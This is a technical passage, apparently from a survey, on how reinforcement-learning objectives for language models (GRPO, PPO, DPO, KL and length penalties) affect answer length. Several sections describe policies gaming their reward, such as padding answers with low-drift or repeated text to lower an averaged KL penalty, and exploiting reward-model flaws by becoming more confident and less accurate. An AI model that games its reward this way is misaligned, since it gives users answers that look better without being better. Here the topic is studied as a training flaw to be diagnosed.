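*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that answers get shorter when accuracy is high and longer when it is low. It describes the effect as minor in GRPO, where right and wrong answers roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that clips updates for whole answers instead of single tokens. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the same bias in a simpler fine-tuning method, where a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers.

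Fatemi and colleagues dispute the explanation behind Dr. GRPO because a longer answer has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor. Their objection holds for the answer's total weight, but at the point where a short and a long answer diverge, each has one token, so only the divisor differs. Their own theorem about two correct answers uses the same ratio of lengths, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems.

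*Ring-Zero* attributes the growth in answer length on easy questions to the opposite practice, weighting every token equally, which it says gives longer answers more credit. A longer answer adds more terms to the update, but their sum is the gradient of that answer's log-probability, which the policy-gradient formula requires. Equal weights don't favour the longer or the shorter answer at the point where the two diverge. The growth might instead have spread from harder questions on which longer reasoning helped.

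GRPO also averages its KL loss over the tokens in each answer, so the pull on a token towards the reference model is ten times weaker in a 1,000-token answer than in a 100-token one. Replacing GRPO's averaging with Dr. GRPO's therefore changes the KL term too, even if β stays the same.

### When advantage estimation changes length

PPO usually has a value network, which predicts the return from each state. Generalised advantage estimation adds up the errors in these predictions from the current token onwards, weighting an error k tokens ahead by λᵏ. λ is often set to 0.95.

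Suppose the value network makes the same prediction throughout an answer, and the final reward is 1 point lower than predicted. The only error occurs at the end token, which gets an advantage of −1. A token 100 positions earlier gets 0.95¹⁰⁰ of that, or −0.006. If the policy could either stop with a wrong answer or write 100 more tokens and still be wrong, training discourages stopping about 170 times as strongly as continuing. When the reward is higher than predicted, training favours stopping.

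Fatemi and colleagues derive the same tendency from the average loss. If R is the error at the end and T is the number of tokens, the average advantage is roughly R/[T(1 − λ)], or 20R/T at λ = 0.95. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on four problems it never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5. The loss fell as answers grew longer.

The push towards longer answers depends on errors in the value network. If every attempt fails and the network predicts −0.5 from the start, R is zero and the push disappears. Setting λ to 1 also removes the discount, but Fatemi and colleagues report that prediction errors then accumulate with length and make training slower or unstable.

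The discount also weakens a KL penalty in the reward. A constant penalty of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.4 over 400 tokens, but with λ at 0.95 it adds up to at most 0.02, unless the value network has learned to predict the rest of the penalty. PPO may therefore shorten answers less than the total penalty suggests.

The reward and the training problems can change answer length substantially, even without a length penalty. Fatemi and colleagues trained two reasoning models with PPO on eight MATH problems. Averaged over four tests, the smaller model's answers shrank from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens and the larger model's from 5,249 to 3,149, with slightly higher accuracy for both. They attribute the change to training on problems that the models could sometimes solve. This is a reason to measure length separately for correct and incorrect answers before blaming a KL term.

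### Dividing the KL sum by length

Dividing the KL sum by the number of tokens stops steady drift from accumulating. The best evidence that this can help is the ten-point drop that *MiniLLM* reports without length normalisation.

But including the average KL per token in the reward creates a new incentive to pad answers. If an answer has a total KL of 10 nats over 100 tokens, its average is 0.1. Adding 100 tokens on which the policy matches the reference model halves the average to 0.05. With a coefficient of 5, which gives the 100-token answer the same penalty as a sum with β = 0.05, the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the padding raises the return by 0.25 without improving the answer. A summed penalty would stay at 0.5 after the same tokens were added.

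If an answer has K nats over T tokens and the policy adds n tokens with d nats each, the average becomes (K + nd)/(T + n), which is lower than before whenever d is below K/T. Padding can therefore lower the average without matching the reference model exactly, and repeated phrases or a copy of the question might be close enough. Each further addition lowers the average by less. A second hundred matching tokens would reduce the penalty in the example by only another 0.083.

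Averaging the KL penalty over tokens also weakens control over long answers. With a coefficient of 5, each nat of KL reduces the reward by 0.05 in a 100-token answer but by only 0.005 in a 1,000-token answer. A policy that exploits errors in the reward model can therefore drift further from the reference model for the same penalty by writing longer answers.

If the average is only in the loss, it doesn't reward the policy for adding tokens, so it creates no incentive to pad. *Distill Where the Student Goes* uses this arrangement but still adds a length penalty to the reward to discourage runaway outputs. Averaging evidently didn't replace every other control on length.

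DPO trains on fixed answers, so the policy can't pad them during training, but the score gap between two answers can still grow just because one has more tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026) prevents this by dividing each answer's summed log-ratio by its length, with β = 5. However, using this mean gives up the link to the length-free optimum of the summed KL penalty.

### Centring the per-token term on zero

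Another remedy is to subtract the average per-token term, so that a typical extra token neither raises nor lowers the return. Yu, Zhang and Xu did this with a running average in one of their two entropy remedies. For a KL penalty that averages 0.02 nats per token, subtracting the average would reduce a token's penalty of 0.03 to 0.01 and turn a penalty of 0.01 into a reward of 0.01.

Yao and colleagues tried a version of this with k3, which is never negative. They multiplied the batch's average KL per token by the number of tokens left in the answer and subtracted the result, which they call a baseline, from the sum of later k3 values. An ordinary baseline must be the same whichever token comes next, but theirs depends on how long the answer turns out to be, so it can change the incentive to continue.

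The tests used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with both the usual KL and the forward KL. Each score is the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts.

| KL and baseline | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL, without | 84.8 | 32.2 | 11.8 | 52.4 |
| Usual KL, with | 68.3 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 47.9 |
| Forward KL, without | 75.6 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 47.8 |
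| Forward KL, with | 75.2 | 20.7 | 10.5 | 46.4 |

The baseline improved only three of the twelve results. Yao and colleagues suspect that the batch average was too coarse an estimate. They report accuracy but not answer length for this test, so the baseline may have removed a length incentive even if it made the models less accurate.

Centring can also reward padding. If the average is 0.02 nats per token and β = 0.05, a hundred tokens that match the reference model add 0.1 to the return. Another hundred add the same amount, whereas the gain would shrink under division by length. Using a separate average for each prompt or stage of the answer would reduce the problem, but any text with less drift than its average would still increase the return.

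### Keeping the term in the loss

Putting the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward is the most direct way to remove the length incentive caused by useless drift, and it doesn't create an incentive to pad answers. However, it also ignores useful drift on later tokens, which is why the optimum differs in the earlier pass/fail example. Each placement gave better accuracy in some experiments, so accuracy doesn't clearly favor either one. Moving an entropy bonus from the reward to the loss also removes its length incentive, although the loss term can still change the probability of stopping.

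### Penalising length directly

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount α per token, or some other function of length, from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives it as r(y) − α|y|, alongside the KL penalty, where |y| is the number of tokens. At the optimum, each extra token multiplies an answer's odds by exp(−α/β). With α = 0.001 and β = 0.05, a hundred extra tokens reduce the odds to 14 per cent of their original value. Two nats of useless drift in the long branch have the same effect, but the policy can unlearn drift and can't avoid a length penalty.

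A length penalty is useful when the reward favors longer answers, for example through an entropy bonus or a reward model's preference for length. If a KL penalty in the reward is already shortening answers, a length penalty makes the problem worse by shortening them further.

Singhal and colleagues added (1 − T/N)·σ to the reward model's score, where T is the answer's length, N is the maximum length they wanted and σ is a moving average of the scores' standard deviation. If N were 200 and σ were 1, each token would lower the score by 0.005, slightly less than the 0.0054 that an extra token added in their WebGPT run. Answers still became longer than the supervised model's, and scores were lower than with standard PPO. Penalising length also often stopped the reward from rising during training, as did penalties that applied only past a threshold.

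Penalties have worked better on reasoning tasks with checkable answers. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models with penalties of different strengths. In many comparisons, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7 per cent of AIME 2024 problems using about 6,600 tokens when trained with a moderate penalty, compared with 19.5 per cent using over 12,000 tokens without one. For Qwen3-1.7B, however, training without a penalty gave about the same accuracy as the best penalty, or slightly higher.

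Nohara and colleagues also found that the most common answer to a problem was correct more often as reasoning got longer, even where single answers became less accurate because they varied more. A developer who takes a majority vote over several answers may therefore want a weaker penalty than one who uses a single answer. The best penalty strength also varied between methods and models, so developers need to search for it.

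Other designs penalize only answers above a length threshold. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes ThinkPrune, which gives no reward to answers above a cutoff, and DAPO's penalty, which starts at a threshold and grows with the excess. Neither adds a length incentive below its threshold. GR3 kept chat answers close to their original length by scaling the score instead of subtracting from it. But any penalty can lead the policy to exploit another flaw in the reward model, as in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues where shorter answers became more confident and less accurate.

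### Sampling without truncation

Hugging Face recommends sampling from the full distribution, which removes the negative average log-ratios that truncated sampling and forced minimum lengths can produce. This recommendation is supported by a mathematical argument rather than by experiments.

As a side effect, the policy occasionally samples a very unlikely token. If such tokens have a total probability of 0.1 per cent at each position, 63 per cent of 1,000-token answers will contain at least one. A developer who needs a restricted vocabulary can rescale the policy's probabilities and use the rescaled values in the log-ratio too. Yang and colleagues did this in their fix, which removed all but one end token from the student's vocabulary.

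### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shorten while KL per token stays level | Useless drift, with KL in the reward | Replace k1 in the reward with k2 in the loss at the same β |
| The KL sum is negative on average | Sampling and scoring use different probabilities | Sample from the full distribution with up-to-date weights |
| Right answers shorten and wrong ones lengthen, even at β = 0 | Loss averaging, or λ below 1 with a poor value network | Weight all tokens equally, or check the value network's errors |
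| Answers end in text with very little drift | KL divided by length, or centred on zero, in the reward | Return to the plain sum |
| Most answers hit the limit during distillation | Mismatched end tokens, or repetition | Compare both models' total stopping probability on finished answers, and measure repetition |
| Answers and entropy grow while the score stays flat | Entropy paid as a reward | Keep entropy only in the loss |
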